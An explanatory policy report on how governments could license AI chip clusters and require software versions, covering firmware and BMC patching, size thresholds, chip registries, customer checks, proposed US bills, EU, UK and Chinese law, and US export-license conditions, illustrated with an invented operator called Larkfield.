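# Government licensing of AI chip clusters and rules on the software they run

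## AI clusters, their operators and the software a rule could reach

Companies train and run large AI models on AI chips, which are processors built for that work, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American chipmaker NVIDIA sells to data centers. One chip is far too slow for the largest jobs, so companies connect thousands of them over a fast network to form a cluster. Governments already restrict who may buy the most powerful chips. They could go further by requiring a cluster license, which is legal permission to operate a cluster, subject to conditions. One possible condition is a version requirement, a rule on which software versions the operator must or may run, and by when.

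No government yet runs such a scheme in full. Parts of it exist in export conditions, cybersecurity law and chipmakers' products, and other parts are proposals.

### Who owns and who runs a cluster

A cluster consists of servers, and a typical AI server holds eight AI chips. The chipmaker designs the chip and writes its firmware, which is low-level software stored on a device to start and control it. A server maker such as Dell, HPE or Lenovo combines the chips with parts and firmware from other suppliers to build the server. NVIDIA also sells complete servers under its own name. The owner pays for the hardware, the operator runs it, and the cloud customer rents time on it. A large AI company may be owner, operator and user at once, or three different firms may fill those roles.

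A rule requiring particular software versions would most naturally apply to the operator, because the operator holds the passwords. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, changing the firmware on an NVIDIA H100 server requires the network address and login of the server's management controller, plus packages from NVIDIA's customer portal. Owners that have leased out their servers and customers who rent a few chips for a week usually have neither the login nor the packages.

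Larkfield is an invented operator that later sections also use as an example. It runs 10,000 H100 chips in 1,250 servers. An investment fund owns a fifth of the servers and leases them to Larkfield. Larkfield uses some of the 10,000 chips for its own work and rents out the rest. Under a cluster license, it would be responsible for all of them, including those the fund owns and those customers rent.

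### The software, from the chip upward

The AI chip's firmware is the lowest layer. NVIDIA writes and cryptographically signs it, and a security component checks it before an H100 can start from it. Larkfield can therefore choose among the versions NVIDIA has released but cannot write its own.

An AI server runs firmware on many components besides its AI chips. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, which covers the July 2026 release for its eight-chip server, lists seven kinds of component on the tray that carries the AI chips. The list for the other tray includes power supplies, network adapters and solid-state drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, each with its own version number. The version numbers suggest releases in March and July 2026. The July release fixed a minor memory leak in the management controller and contained no fixes for the AI chips'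 tray. The latest firmware release therefore need not contain any fixes for the chips a regulator cares about.

That controller, called the baseboard management controller (BMC), is a small separate computer inside the server that lets staff control the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system, even when the server is shut down, and operators often overlook its updates, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) noted in an alert. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, calls the BMC's firmware "highly privileged". An attacker who controls this firmware can run the server remotely and bypass ordinary security tools.

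A fix for BMC software can also pass through more than one company before operators can install it. AMI writes BMC software that several server makers build into their machines. On March 11, 2025, AMI released a patch for a flaw that let attackers bypass the login. The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability* (2025) reported that operators then had to wait for their server maker to add the patch to its firmware, and that installing it meant taking the machine out of service. One affected model was HPE's Cray XD670, a server for eight AI chips. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record of the flaw, shows that it was added to the US list of flaws under active attack on June 25, with a July 16 deadline to fix it. If a version requirement set its deadline from AMI's release date, an operator could be in breach before its server maker had supplied an update.

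Server makers also pass AI chip firmware from chipmakers to operators. Dell's *PowerEdge* support pages, for example, direct customers to Dell's own site for H100 firmware.

NVIDIA also writes the driver, the software layer above the firmware through which the operating system and other programs use the chip. The operator normally installs it, though a customer who rents whole servers may do so instead. NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes separate branches for early adopters, for production use and for customers who want to stay on one branch for years, so several drivers are current at any time.

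The operating system is usually a version of Linux. Canonical, which publishes the widely used Ubuntu version, brought a security release forward in May 2026 because of "Copy Fail", a flaw that could let a user with an ordinary account gain higher privileges (*Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule*, 2026). Such a flaw is serious on a cluster that many customers share. Operators sometimes have to check the other layers of software before they update one. NVIDIA's July firmware release, for example, supports four named operating system versions.

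The next layer of software divides the cluster among its users. Virtualization software splits one server into several that behave like separate machines. Containers package a program with everything it needs to run, and Kubernetes is a common tool for managing them across many servers. The Kubernetes project maintains its three most recent minor releases at a time, according to its *Releases* page. A job scheduler assigns chips to jobs. The best known, Slurm, runs on more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA announced its purchase of Slurm's developer, SchedMD, and said that Slurm would remain open source. Kubernetes is also open source. An operator may alter and rebuild open-source code, so a version number at this level is weaker evidence of what is running than the version number on signed firmware.

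The top layer is the program the customer writes, which the customer can change several times a day. A version requirement would do little here because nobody issues approved versions of a customer's training code. A rule about that code would also govern what people compute rather than how well an operator maintains its machines.

The layers between the firmware and the customer's program change at quite different speeds:

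| Layer | New versions | Fixes for existing versions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A new branch about every three months; a production branch twice a year | Quarterly, for one year or three years | NVIDIA |
| Operating system kernel (Ubuntu) | Regular updates about every four weeks | Serious security flaws in two-week cycles | Canonical |
| Container management (Kubernetes) | Three minor releases under maintenance at once | About one year | Kubernetes |
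| Job scheduler (Slurm) | Every six months | Security fixes for 18 months | Jacobsen (2026), in *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* |

None of these timetables is binding on the company that publishes it. NVIDIA describes its driver schedule as general guidance that it can change at its discretion. Cisco (2026) warns in a setup guide for one of its GPU servers that vendors can replace or withdraw firmware and drivers. A regulator that wrote "the current version" into a license would therefore let private companies decide part of what the license requires.

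### Three reasons to require a version

Regulators could want a version requirement for three separate reasons, and each would ask something different of Larkfield.

**Protecting models and data from theft.** A trained AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy, and a cluster also holds customers' data. A rule meant to prevent theft would require security fixes wherever an intruder might get in. After a flaw like AMI's, Larkfield would have to update 1,250 management controllers. After one like Copy Fail, it would have to update the kernel on every affected server, while a flaw in Slurm might need fixing only on the machines that run Slurm. The exact version hardly matters as long as it contains the fix. Larkfield wants most of these fixes anyway, since it would lose customers after a theft, so disputes would mostly be about timing. A regulator could reasonably accept a stopgap. For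 example, Larkfield could remove much of the danger without installing anything by cutting its management controllers off from every other network until the next maintenance window.

**Keeping reporting or location software in place.** A government may want to know where chips are or how heavily an operator uses them. The closest legislative example is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress against chip smuggling. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable safeguards, including on-site audits and location checks in which a chip responds to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near the server.

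For this purpose, a particular program must be present, unaltered and running. Larkfield would need it on all 1,250 servers, reporting on all 10,000 chips. Larkfield could comply with a two-year-old version of the program, but would be in breach if an administrator had removed it, even with every security patch installed.

Such software is not hard to build. NVIDIA already offers Fleet Intelligence, an optional service in which a small open-source program on each server sends NVIDIA data about the chips' condition. Once a day or on demand, the service can also check the chips' firmware by attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of the firmware or software it has loaded. Fleet Intelligence would only partly work for Larkfield. It monitors chips of the H100's generation, but its attestation works only on the two newer generations. The data also goes to NVIDIA rather than to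 a government, and the program runs on top of the operating system, where Larkfield's own staff could delete it.

Moving the reporting function down into signed firmware would make it much harder to remove, but would also add new code to every chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to the bill on the ground that a compulsory location feature could give attackers a way in. Any added code carries some risk, so the objection does not settle whether the feature is worth having. But a government that requires such software also takes on the job of getting it patched.

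If a chip's firmware handles reporting or produces the evidence a regulator relies on, a flaw in that firmware could let an operator send false reports. Publishing a corrected version is not enough, because the flawed one still has a valid signature and an operator who wants to cheat can load it again. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) examines this problem. The remedy is rollback protection, which uses a hardware counter that can only increase to stop a chip from loading firmware older than a set version. A chip will accept any signed release numbered above its counter, so a flawed release stays usable on each chip until someone raises that chip's counter. The chipmaker must therefore fix the flaw, and the operator must install the fix and raise the counter.

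This is the strictest of the three demands on Larkfield. It would have to install a stated minimum firmware version on each of the 10,000 chips, raise each chip's counter and supply evidence that it had done so. A network barrier would not be a substitute, because the regulator is worried about Larkfield itself. Larkfield also could not return to the old firmware if the new version crashed its jobs. An operator guarding only against thieves will want to keep that option, but this rule is meant to remove it.

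Whether a regulator can rely on an operator's own account of its patching depends on whom the government distrusts. If the concern is theft by outsiders, the regulator and operator have roughly the same interests, and the operator's account may be good enough. It is worth little if the operator itself might hide chips or falsify reports. A license that requires "up-to-date software" without saying why leaves unclear which of these threats it is meant to address.

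### Permission for a cluster and permission for a chip

The word "license" can also mean a chip license, a digitally signed file that a suitably designed chip needs to keep working. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licenses to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computing.

In Petrie's design, the file contains the identity of one chip, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Before it starts computing, the chip checks that the file has the chip's identity and the regulator's signature, and that the license number is higher than any it has already used. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero unless another valid file is waiting. Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is about a week of continuous work at 1.7 billion cycles a second.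 At that rate, Larkfield would need about 10,000 new files every week. Software could handle most of the traffic, and a regulator could grant larger allowances. However, a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off, which some firmware updates require.

A cluster license is a legal document, so if Larkfield broke its terms, the machines would keep running until a regulator or a court intervened. A chip license acts on the hardware directly and needs no inspector, but it does not establish whether Larkfield has patched its management controllers. A government could adopt either one alone, or combine them by withholding chip licenses from an operator that had lost its cluster license. Permits for a data center's power supply, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*, are separate from both.

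### What exists and what remains a proposal

Much of the technology is already on the market. Petrie cites NVIDIA's product documentation for the H100's signed firmware and rollback protection, and Fleet Intelligence is generally available. Export controls on chips are already in force. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms by readiness for use. Ansari rated export controls, physical inspection and a cloud provider's power to cut off a customer as deployable now, but found that licenses enforced by the hardware itself still needed research and development. In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware version of these licenses might be ready within a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a central authority grant or refuse each license renewal, and predicts that chipmakers would probably build in the necessary features only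 under a regulation or treaty.

None of Ansari's 20 mechanisms is a license to operate a cluster. The closest American precedent was a 2023 executive order that required reports about large clusters, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Current US policy on licensing concerns AI models instead, and the executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for them. The Center for American Progress quotes this disclaimer but argues that the administration's actions amount to licensing anyway.

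The Chip Security Act has advanced further than the other proposals. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), and by November it was under negotiation for the annual defense bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on December 8 that a senior House Republican had released the defense bill's text, which included measures to restrict China's access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

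## Which clusters would need a license

A law that requires licenses for clusters needs a threshold, since nobody proposes to license a laboratory with one server. Lawmakers could base the threshold on the number of chips, their combined computing speed, the speed of the network between them or the electrical power they draw. The choice matters because each measure would exempt different operators, even though simple arithmetic converts one measure into another for a given type of chip.

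### From operations per second to chips and megawatts

The best-known threshold comes from the revoked US executive order of October 2023. Its reporting duty applied to clusters in a single data center, connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

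An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the reporting threshold of 10<sup>20</sup>. Larkfield has 10,000, a tenth of that number, so it would not have had to report its cluster.

That result depends on the number format, which the order did not specify. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which lowers the threshold to 50,000 chips. NVIDIA also advertises double that speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, and using that speed would lower the threshold to 25,000 chips. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 excluded sparse speeds and raised the network figure to 300 Gbit/s. A licensing law would also have to specify which speed counts, or operators would choose whichever one kept them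 below the threshold.

Electrical power is easier to convert into a number of chips. NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the processors, fans and network adapters but not the power used to cool the building.

| Threshold | Equivalent in H100 chips | Maximum server load |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, 16-bit | 100,000 | 128 MW |
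| 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, 8-bit | 50,000 | 64 MW |
| 10 MW | about 7,800 | 10 MW |
| 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 1.3 MW |
| 1 MW | about 780 | 1 MW |

Thresholds of 1,000 chips and 1 MW are therefore nearly the same, and both are about a hundred times lower than the order's. A US export rule of January 2025, since abandoned, set a similar threshold by exempting orders of about 1,700 advanced GPUs, according to Security Magazine's *Biden Administration Proposes Framework for AI Chip Exports*. Larkfield, at almost 13 MW, is far above all three lower thresholds.

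The right threshold depends on the purpose of the license. The 2023 order also required reports on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster at the order's cluster threshold could do that many operations in 12 days at full theoretical speed. Larkfield would need 116 days, or about 290 if its training jobs reached 40% of that speed. An operator with a cluster below the threshold could therefore still train a model large enough to require a report.

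A high threshold covers only the few clusters that could train the largest models quickly. It does much less to prevent theft, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Many large models can each fit on a single eight-chip server, and a thief needs only one copy. A government worried mainly about theft would want a low threshold, or one based on which models a cluster stores.

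### How operators could stay below the line

The order counted only machines in one data center. A company with 120,000 H100s split evenly between two data centers would have had 60% of the threshold in each and no duty to report, at least by the 16-bit calculation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. They expect large runs to stay in a few big data centers unless an agreement prohibits them, and to spread out covertly if one does. A license requirement would give operators less reason than a prohibition to accept the inconvenience of splitting a job, though that reason would grow as the license became more burdensome.

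A cheaper way to avoid the license is to split the company on paper. Under a 1,000-chip threshold, Larkfield could place its chips in eleven subsidiaries with about 910 each and need no license. The usual remedy is to count all chips under common control together. This covers subsidiaries, but not independent companies that pool their chips for one job.

Network speed is a useful test of whether chips can work together on training. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange intermediate results, while a chip answering a user's question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside, which could serve users efficiently but not join a large training run efficiently. A license meant to monitor training could exempt clusters built this way, but the exemption would be a mistake if the license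 were meant to protect models from theft, because finished models run on these clusters. A speed threshold in a law also gives operators a reason to buy equipment just under it. The 2023 order applied only to clusters with links faster than 100 Gbit/s, so it did not cover a cluster with links of exactly that speed.

Faster chips change what each of these measures covers. NVIDIA's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A thousand B200s match the speed of 2,250 H100s, so a rule that counts chips becomes looser with each generation. A rule based on computing speed instead covers smaller and smaller installations, since about 44,000 B200s reach 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A rule based on power also becomes looser, but more slowly, because a megawatt supports about 560 B200s, with about 1.6 times the combined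 speed of the H100s it could run. But a power threshold counts every machine in the building, so a 1 MW data center that only stores bank records would need a license even if it had no AI chips.

A threshold is still possible despite these defects. Weighting each chip by its speed and adding up the total across all sites under common control would fix most of them, provided the regulator could revise the weights. The regulator would still need to know where the chips were.

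### Owners, operators and a chip registry

The 2023 order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster to report it. That wording would be awkward here, because the investment fund owns 2,000 of the 10,000 chips that Larkfield runs. If the threshold were 9,000 chips, a licensing rule based on ownership would cover neither company, while one based on operation would cover Larkfield.

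A chip registry would make such a rule much easier to apply. It would list each AI chip's serial number, owner, operator and location, and the parties would update the entry whenever they sold, leased or moved the chip. The regulator could then add up an operator's chips across sites and subsidiaries and compare the total with what the operator had declared. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed a registry for tracking large aggregations of hardware. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, submitted it as part of a comment on the Commerce Department's draft reporting rule. The comment also asked that companies' quarterly reports include an up-to-date overview of their security practices, which would naturally cover patching (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The United States has adopted neither idea.

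Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. A few companies make nearly all AI chips, so a regulator could start counting there, whereas covert data centers may be hard to find. They would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep them under observation. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. Having chips report their own location would probably require better protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

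A registry depends on accurate entries, and the first ones would be the hardest to get right because companies have already sold and resold chips for years without one. The chipmaker's own records may not show where those chips are now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to a company called Megaspeed. The exchange was part of an inquiry into the diversion of chips to China. A registry would at least give officials a record to check such statements against, including the last known holder of a missing chip.

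### Identity checks on customers

Even a perfect registry would not show who rents the chips. A developer could rent 900 from each of several operators without appearing in it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose closing this gap with a rule like banking's "know your customer" requirement, under which banks must verify whose money they handle. Compute providers, companies that give others access to computing power, would have to verify the identity of customers who used more than a set amount.

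The scheme's threshold measures use rather than capacity. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and multiplying chip-hours by the speed of the chip gives the total number of operations. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s from Larkfield for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per chip-hour, the theoretical maximum is 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Larkfield can calculate this from its invoices without looking at the customer's code or data, so the scheme requires little information that providers don't already have.

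Above the threshold, a provider would gather information about the customer, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report customers who matched the government's "high-risk" profile, and the government could require it to deny some of them access. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and regularly revise the threshold with the industry's advice. Egan and Heim reject a blanket ban on Chinese customers using American cloud services, arguing that it would cost US firms business and push China toward its own suppliers. They see rented access as having an advantage over exported chips because a provider can limit or end it at any time.

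A customer might still stay under the threshold at each provider by splitting a job among several, a problem that also exists in banking. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They recommend that the government publish guidance on information sharing under antitrust law, since competing companies may otherwise fear prosecution for exchanging details about their customers.

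Another gap is that a company that uses its own chips has no customer to check. Egan and Heim suggest that such a company might keep equivalent records, but they leave the details to further research. When they wrote, US cloud providers did not have to actively verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI computing. The Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule for foreign customers in January 2024.

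Identity checks wouldn't replace cluster licenses, because Larkfield could verify every customer's identity and still run management controllers with a two-year-old flaw. But the checks would give a regulator a list of the companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, and licensing could start from that list.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bills

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a model bill for lawmakers that came close to a cluster license. *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the draft clause by clause. The bill would have created a new agency and sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. Systems trained with fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations would start in the lowest tier, free of restrictions. Larkfield's customer with 1,000 chips would pass that threshold after about a month at 40% of full speed. Systems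 in the next tier would need registration and monthly tests, and systems rated "high-concern" or above would need permits.

The bill required four separate permits for those systems, covering the hardware, training, possession of the trained model and its deployment. The hardware permit applied to a specific collection of machines, and anyone who wanted to add to it or change it substantially had to apply again. If Larkfield held such a permit, adding 200 servers would probably require a new application, but replacing a few failed chips presumably would not. Much would depend on how the agency interpreted "substantially" and how fast it worked.

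Officials would have scored each hardware application on the applicant's plans for checking customers, cybersecurity and preventing physical theft. A software version requirement would fit under cybersecurity, but scoring would suit it badly because an operator with strong physical security and old firmware might still earn enough points to pass. The agency could instead have made particular precautions compulsory, and the bill listed outside audits, penetration testing and limits on computing use as examples. Penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in, could reveal missing patches that a written plan would not show.

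The group's second draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, regulated hardware more lightly. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the act would set minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks at AI data centers. Permits would apply to deploying models, after a review by independent auditors. The summary in the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible AI Act (RAIA)* (2025) also lists hardware monitoring among the main policies. Minimum standards work better for security fixes than a score does, because an operator has to meet each standard.

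The 2025 draft exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. That test suits developers but would work poorly for clusters. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, running all of Larkfield's chips for a year would cost about $175 million, so no customer could spend $1 billion there in less than five years. Yet Larkfield might well store a copy of a model that cost $1 billion to train elsewhere.

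### Bills before the US Congress

The American bills that attracted the most attention in late 2026 concern models and the companies that develop them. Hashim and colleagues compare three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing law because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Its July version (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, which a company that only rents out chips does not do.

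The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes duties for "frontier labs", such as safety frameworks and incident reports. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let the regulator require companies to stay within bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Chips are the most obvious input, so the regulator could perhaps limit how many a developer used. Such a limit would affect Larkfield through its customers. As described, none of the three bills would give Larkfield its own duties unless it developed frontier models.

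Other American texts do mention hardware or data centers, but they stop short of a cluster license:

- S. 2938, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would require a plan that recommends licensing requirements and outlines proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware.
- S. 5616, a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress that expired with that Congress, defined a "covered data center" and warned against requirements that would bar new entrants.
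- A House draft from June 2026 would order studies of data-center security, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.
- U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is aimed at data centers themselves, but a moratorium is a halt and not a set of operating conditions.

### Existing law in Europe and China

European law already requires many operators to patch their systems. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for important sectors, including cloud computing and data-center services, and member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law. It generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff whose annual turnover or balance sheet is no more than €10 million. If Larkfield were based in the EU, it would be covered even if it ran its cluster with 30 people, because its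 income and the value of its chips are both far above €10 million.

Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which is already in force and applies directly across the EU, details the duties of cloud and data-center companies. They must apply security patches within a reasonable time after release, test them before using them on live systems, and check that they come from a trusted source and are intact. An operator may skip a patch if the disadvantages outweigh the security benefit, but must document why. The regulation doesn't specify a software version or a number of days, leaving most of the judgment to the operator.

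NIS2 requires companies within its scope to register, but they do not need a license to start operating. It also treats providing the building and providing the computing as separate services. A landlord who provides space, power and cooling is a data-center provider, even if the landlord cannot log in to any server inside. Larkfield, which rents out computing power over a network, would count as a cloud provider. The directive's definition of data-center services excludes a company's own data center if it is used only for that company's purposes, so this part of the law may not cover an AI developer with a private cluster.

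Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would bring data centers under the country's cybersecurity regulations from 1 MW of capacity, or from 10 MW if a company uses the site only for itself. Those thresholds equal roughly 780 H100s for a commercial site and 7,800 for a private one. The bill covers all kinds of computing, and operators would have to manage risks and report incidents but would not need prior permission. Lawmakers could still use it as an example of a power threshold that depends on whether a company serves others or only itself.

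In China, companies that sell data-center services, which include renting out computing resources, need a telecommunications business license for that category. Under rules dating from 2012, applicants must pass a technical review and build a platform that tracks the network resources they provide to customers. They must also build an information security management system that keeps access logs and helps the authorities find and remove prohibited content. Permission to operate therefore already depends on having particular software. But the software is meant to control information on the internet, the requirement has no threshold based on AI chips, and the license covers selling services, not a company's private use of its own machines.

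### Arguments over licensing operators

Supporters of licensing can point to a weakness in rules that apply only to AI developers. Egan and Heim observe that the leading companies' promises on cybersecurity would be effective only if compute providers also carried them out. A developer renting from Larkfield can update its own programs but has no access to the servers' management controllers. Large customers can demand patching in their contracts, but a customer with 50 chips has little bargaining power, and neither party to the contract suffers all the harm if a thief uses a stolen model to attack someone else.

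Chips are also physical objects that a regulator can count. A company can copy a model or describe it misleadingly, but 10,000 H100s need a building and a power supply. Honest operators would apply for licenses, but dangerous ones could hide their chips or spread them over small sites. This is a serious limit if the aim is to find secret training. It matters less if the aim is to prevent theft, since the models most worth stealing are likely to be on the clusters of well-known companies.

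The main argument against licensing is that officials could abuse their discretion. The 2024 model bill allowed them to weigh an applicant's reputation and resources, and Mowshowitz worried that they could use this to favor insiders, punish people they disliked or lock out newcomers. He also recognized that companies can obey precise rules while defeating their purpose. The choice between discretion and precise rules is easier for software versions than for judging whether a model is safe, because a server either has the fix or does not. A law could oblige the regulator to license every operator that meets published conditions. Officials would still need discretion over exceptions, for example when an operator asks for more time because an update crashes its jobs.

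Some critics object to permits on principle. Mowshowitz quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning censorship before publication. The objection is strongest against permits to train or release a model, because American courts might treat those activities as a form of speech. A license condition requiring management controllers to have current fixes would be easier to defend, because it regulates the upkeep of machines. But a regulator that could shut down a cluster over a missed update could also silence whoever was using it.

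Ordinary cybersecurity law may be enough, without a license, if the danger is outside thieves. NIS2 already requires patching and lets supervisors inspect companies and order them to fix problems. A license adds more when the government distrusts the operator, because it requires the operator to declare its chips and submit evidence before starting, and lets the regulator withdraw permission later. This suggests a general patching duty for many operators and a license for the much smaller number whose clusters could train the most powerful models.

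## License conditions attached to exported chips

The United States already requires a license to export the most powerful AI chips to many countries. An export license only permits shipment of the chips, but the government can demand promises before granting one. Some of those promises concern how a foreign operator will run its cluster for years afterward.

### How a license reaches an operator abroad

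The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the export licenses. A factory in Taiwan makes most of NVIDIA's AI chips, but US law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or manufacturing equipment. A buyer may need BIS's permission again to send a controlled chip on to another country.

Suppose Larkfield is based outside the United States, is already running its 10,000 H100s and wants 10,000 more. BIS could refuse the license unless Larkfield accepts yearly security audits. Larkfield would probably agree, because it would struggle to find comparable chips elsewhere. But if it plans no third order, BIS has little leverage once the second batch is running, because the chips work without further American permission and US officials can inspect a foreign data center only if the operator and the host country let them in.

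BIS could still punish an exporter that broke the rules or cut Larkfield off from American goods. Losing that access would worry a company that wants the next generation of chips, but not one set up for a single purchase that will soon be dissolved. BIS might also try to stop NVIDIA from supplying firmware updates, but this would leave the cluster with known flaws, which a patching condition is supposed to prevent.

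US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, the Singapore-based NVIDIA customer mentioned at the Senate hearing, helped smuggle NVIDIA products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing. Investigating after delivery is slower than refusing a shipment.

### The Validated End User conditions

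A government can keep its leverage over a buyer by granting the buyer a status that the government can revoke. Under the Validated End User program, BIS vets a foreign company once, and suppliers can then ship to it without a separate license each time. BIS opened the program to data centers in the fall of 2024. Applicants had to describe their customers and security, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

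The Biden administration expanded the program in January 2025 as part of the "diffusion rule", which limited AI chip exports to most of the world. An official notice, *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), describes two kinds of status. A "universal" user could build data centers in almost any country under a single authorization, while a "national" user had limits on its total computing power. Both were for companies that owned their computing capacity. An owner that could not vouch for everything in the application had to name the other companies involved in running the data center. The investment fund that owns 2,000 of Larkfield's chips would therefore probably have had to name Larkfield.

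BIS attached 19 conditions to the status, and several of them dealt with software and security:

- The data center had to meet the standards of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's program for approving cloud services, plus nine additional controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year.
- The operator had to install "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering".
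- Copies of the most advanced AI models had to be on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data.
- Any connection fast enough for a thief to copy such a model in six months or less had to go through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a model that takes up one terabyte, that means any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second.
- Twice a year, on February 1 and August 1, the company had to report how many chips of each type it had in each facility, including those it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.

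None of the 19 conditions named a firmware version for AI chips. The operator's duty to install patches came from FedRAMP, whose requirements were written for government cloud services. FedRAMP draws these requirements from a catalog of controls by the standards agency NIST, and one control requires organizations to install security updates for software and firmware within a set period. Two of the nine additional controls also concerned software. One requires a list of programs that may not run, and the other lets only users with special privileges install software.

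Yearly certification is a weak check on patching, because an operator could pass its assessment in January and then neglect updates until the next one. The conditions partly addressed this by requiring the operator to tell BIS whenever it failed to meet any of them, but this relied on the operator to report itself. The chip reports had a similar gap, since a company that sold a server on February 2 would not have to report the sale until August.

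A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or everywhere, and BIS could refuse it further chips. This is a strong threat to a global cloud company that builds new data centers every year, but a weaker one to an operator with a single finished data center.

Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), buyers in the United States' closest partner countries could avoid most of these conditions by signing a single certificate. In it, they promised not to resell the chips to prohibited users or use them to train the largest models for companies from outside those countries. They made no promises about patching. The exporter had to file the certificate with BIS only once the buyer's chips reached a combined "total processing performance" of 253 million.

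That unit avoids one of the problems with the 2023 executive order's threshold. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 whether it works on 16-bit numbers or on 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, so operators cannot lower their total by choosing a format. The filing threshold was equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, and Larkfield would have been below it.

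Few of these conditions had time to matter. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The expanded program depended on that rule, but the 2024 data-center program came from an earlier one, so the rescission did not by itself abolish it. The ordinary license requirements for advanced chips also remained. BIS's website still has the text of the 19 conditions, which a future administration could use as a draft.

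### The H200 rule and a withdrawn draft

The next major change made exports easier. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January 2026 and covers chips such as NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licenses to export these chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case when the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. The H200 qualifies because its processing performance is the same as the H100's, but the newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. The policy was still in place in early December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

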